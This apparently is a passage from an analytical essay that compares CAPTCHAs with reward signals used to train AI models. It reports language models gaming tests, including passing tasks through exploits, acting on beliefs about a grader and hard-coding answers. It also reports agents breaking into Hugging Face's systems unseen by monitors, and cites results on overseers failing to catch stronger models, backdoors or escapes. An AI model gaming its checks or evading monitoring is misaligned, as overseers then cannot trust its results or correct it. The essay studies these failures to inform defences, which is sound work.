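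| Stronger policy, much better at exploits | 0.40 | 0.20 | 67% |

The numbers are invented, but they show why capability alone does not determine the share of sound work. Both stronger policies produce more sound work and more exploits than the weaker one, and the share depends on which of the two grows by the larger factor. If a single exploit could do serious harm, the developer should also care about x itself, which doubles between the first and second rows even though the share of sound work rises.

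#### Stronger models on the same tests

Real programming tests show both effects. Iyengar compared 17 models on short problems that had both a basic and a more thorough set of tests. The basic tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those from GPT-4o. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found on the same benchmark that passing programs were more likely to be correct if they came from a stronger model.

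The two findings are compatible because a stronger model writes fewer wrong programs in the first place. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 85%, and the tests accept every correct program:

| Model | h | x | Share of passing programs that are sound | Likelihood ratio of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.10 | 0.90 × 0.015 = 0.0135 | 88% | 67 |
| Strong | 0.85 | 0.15 × 0.31 = 0.0465 | 95% | 3.2 |

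The tests have become much worse at telling good programs from bad, but the developer has more reason to expect a good program before running them. Nothing similar offsets the decline of CAPTCHAs, because better bots do not raise the proportion of visitors who are people.

A developer can sometimes correct for a stronger model's advantage in getting wrong answers accepted. Iyengar also compared two models on mathematics problems scored by 19 reward models. With a fixed threshold, 16 of the reward models accepted the stronger model's wrong answers more often than the weaker model's. The difference disappeared after he set a separate threshold for each model so that 90% of its correct answers passed. This correction isn't possible with a test that only passes or fails a program, because there is no threshold to adjust.

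#### Tasks at the edge of a policy's ability

Exploits are likely to make up a larger share of rewarded outputs on hard tasks, where a policy produces little sound work. On a task that the policy cannot solve, every rewarded output is an exploit, however rare exploits are. A high average across many tasks can hide this.

The available evidence fits this reasoning. In Gui's study, more models tended to try cheating on tasks at the edge of the models' ability. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of programming problems, found that Anthropic's reasoning models exploited tests less as they became more capable, but could not rule out that the exploits had moved to harder tasks. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) reaches a related result in a mathematical model of people facing a scoring rule. Everyone who can benefit from manipulation chooses it once honest improvement requires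 too much effort.

Developers tend to give better policies harder tasks, because a policy learns nothing more from a task it always solves. This could keep a policy near the limit of its ability throughout training, so exploits could still increase its reward even as it improves. The studies did not measure this effect, which is inferred from their results.

A falling pass rate can be a good sign if the model is using fewer exploits. On SWE-bench Pro, Luo and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, but the number passed without a violation rose from 13 (27% of passes) to 32 (89%). Fable 5 had used an exploit on 12 of the 13 tasks that Fable 5.1 no longer passed. Fable 5's count of 13 passes without a violation may understate its honest work, since a single exploit marked a task as a violation.

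### Identity does not establish quality

Websites could replace puzzles with cryptographic keys and trusted devices, but this would not help an AI developer. A signature on an output would confirm only that the policy produced it, not that the output is correct.

Reputation is also less useful to a developer than to a website. An account's history helps a website because the same person usually keeps using the account. Training changes a policy at every step, so the policy's record describes earlier versions that may have behaved differently.

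The closest equivalent to checking a visitor's origin is checking how the policy produced an output. Luo and colleagues' AI judges did this by reading the record of each attempt as well as the result. Such a check can catch work that satisfies a test without doing the task. For example, one task in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* called for a program that simulates fluid flow. A 134-line program earned full marks without simulating anything, by using exact solutions printed in the task's instructions.

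A record of the work can rule out copying, but it is only partial evidence of quality, because a policy can do all the work itself and still get the answer wrong.

### Who knows the right answer

A CAPTCHA's maker usually knows the answer before anyone sees the puzzle, as Liu and colleagues did with their generated puzzles, so marking responses requires no judgement. The old printed words in reCAPTCHA were an exception, and for those the service relied on the reading that visitors agreed on.

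A reward source has the same advantage when it marks arithmetic with a known result, but it has no such answer for a research plan, an essay or advice about an unusual legal problem. Even a reference answer may be wrong. In the benchmark with 28 defects, three models produced identical currency figures that contradicted the reference, which included a scale factor that the instructions never defined.

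Agreement among the models was a useful warning in that case, but judges can also agree on a mistake. Iyengar analysed 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems and found that at least six of eight AI judges accepted a third of them. He then compared a single judgement with the majority of nine:

| Answers to mathematics problems | Accepted by one judgement | Accepted by a majority of nine |
|---|---|---|
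| Correct | 93.1% | 95.5% |
| Wrong | 50.7% | 53.4% |

The majority vote accepted more wrong answers because most of the judges accepted many of the same ones. On a set of hard science questions, the judges' mistakes overlapped less, and a majority vote of nine accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers than a single judgement did. Adding judgements helps only to the extent that their errors fall on different answers.

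### Whether checking is easier than producing

A reward source may not need to be as capable as the policy it trains, because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. A sudoku can take an hour to solve but a minute to check. If this holds for most work, a modest reward source could supervise a much stronger policy.

Formal mathematics is the best case because a proof checker can mechanically verify each step of a proof that may have taken years to find. Stroebl and colleagues contrast such checkers, which never accept a false proof, with software tests and AI judges, which sometimes accept wrong answers. Generating more attempts therefore helps with a proof checker, but with an imperfect test it also gives wrong answers more chances to pass.

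Even with a perfect proof checker, someone still has to judge whether the statement it checked is the one the developer wanted. ImpossibleBench shows the same problem in software, where passing the tests can mean violating the instructions.

Checking also becomes harder as work gets larger, because the parts of a program can interact in more ways than anyone can test. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the gap between agents' scores on visible and hidden tests tended to grow with the size of the program. The largest gap was 21 percentage points for programs whose reference version was under 10,000 lines. For those over 25,000 lines, it was 100 points, which means a program passed all the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Letting the agents search for longer did not reliably close the gap. But program size explained only about a fifth of the variation, so size alone was a poor predictor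 of how hard a program was to check.

A judge that is skilled at its task can still be easy to fool. FAR.AI researchers trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any person. Training the opponent took less than 14% as much computing as training KataGo, and it won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of the program. Most reward models, unlike KataGo, are not designed to withstand opponents.

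#### When the overseer is weaker

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how well oversight works as the gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees grows. They had AI models play four games in which an overseer tried to catch or resist an opponent. They rated the models' general ability on the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point lead corresponds to ten wins for every loss.

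| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success against an opponent 400 points stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify a hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the true side of an argument | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a deliberate flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

The Debate result is hardly better than the others, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. The estimates already account for oversight in stages, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks the next. Success generally fell further as the gap widened.

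The type of task also mattered. In Debate, more capable models were better judges but no better at misleading a judge. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped attackers more than reviewers, mainly because stronger attackers more often wrote a flaw that worked. Their working flaws were no harder to detect. Developers may therefore improve their chances by choosing forms of oversight that favour the checker.

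These figures are rough guides to AI training at best. The games were simple, the opponents misbehaved because they were prompted to, and the 400-point estimates rely on trends fitted to models available in early 2025. The overseers also lacked a developer's main advantage, the ability to retrain the opponent. Still, the results are evidence against assuming that checking is always easy enough for a weaker judge.

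### Whether a policy is an attacker

AI safety researchers have borrowed from computer security for years. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) suggested isolating an agent from its reward signal, much as security engineers isolate untrusted software. It also warned that inputs designed to fool a learned reward are only one form of reward hacking. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* argues more broadly that both fields have to anticipate clever ways around a defence.

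Training can find a weakness in a reward signal without any planning. In Pan and colleagues' simulations, the larger traffic policies stopped a car on the ramp because that raised the average speed, and nothing in the experiment required them to understand the flaw. Critics of the comparison argue that a security engineer, by contrast, faces someone who studies the defence and plans around it. FAR.AI partly agrees, noting in its article that the "adversary" may be a fairly simple optimisation process. The comparison is closer when a policy acts on its beliefs about the grader, as the later versions of o3 did.

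#### Control and pressure

A developer has far more control over a policy than a website has over its visitors. The developer chooses the training data, can read every output, and can stop training or return to an earlier version, as Anthropic did when it discarded three days of work. But being able to read a policy's weights doesn't mean the developer understands them.

Control also makes it possible to test repairs properly. One of Luo and colleagues' repairs blocked the recorded exploit but left the protected information available by another route. They therefore ran new attempts after each repair and examined the passes again. With the final versions of three repairs, no new attempt reached the protected information, and every pass was legitimate. A website can also test its defences, but it cannot make its real attackers try again under observation.

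The physical world may restrict what a policy can do to its reward source. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) notes that an agent cannot feed a reward model arbitrary inputs, because it has to bring about the corresponding events in its environment. This constrains a robot that has to move objects in front of a camera, but it probably constrains a language model much less, because the model's text goes straight to the reward model.

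Despite these advantages, the developer puts far more pressure on the test than most attackers do. A website attacker pays for each attempt and stops when the attack is no longer profitable, whereas a developer pays for the policy's attempts and wants to run as many as will improve it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* argues that fixing exploits by hand will eventually fail, because the optimisation pressure keeps growing and longer tasks offer more ways to cheat.

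The same essay argues that current training is still far from that limit, citing an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. By its account, the agents had no way to report that their tasks were impossible, in some cases because necessary files were missing. They discussed their plans in fairly plain English, but the monitoring did not catch them. Better engineering could have prevented much of this without solving the general problem of specifying a reward.

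One remedy it proposes has no real counterpart in CAPTCHAs. The policy could appeal against a faulty task or test by supplying evidence that is easy to check, such as the name of a missing file. To discourage confident but baseless appeals, the policy would also have to state each appeal's probability of success, and would lose reward according to the squared error of that estimate. If it stated 90% and the appeal failed, the penalty would be 0.9², or 0.81, compared with 0.04 if it had stated 20%.

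An attacker has no reason to tell a website about a flaw in its CAPTCHA, but a model may report a flaw in its tests if training rewards it for doing so. ImpossibleBench found that, even without such training, an instruction to stop and report faulty tests nearly eliminated GPT-5's exploits on one set of puzzles, though it worked less well on o3.
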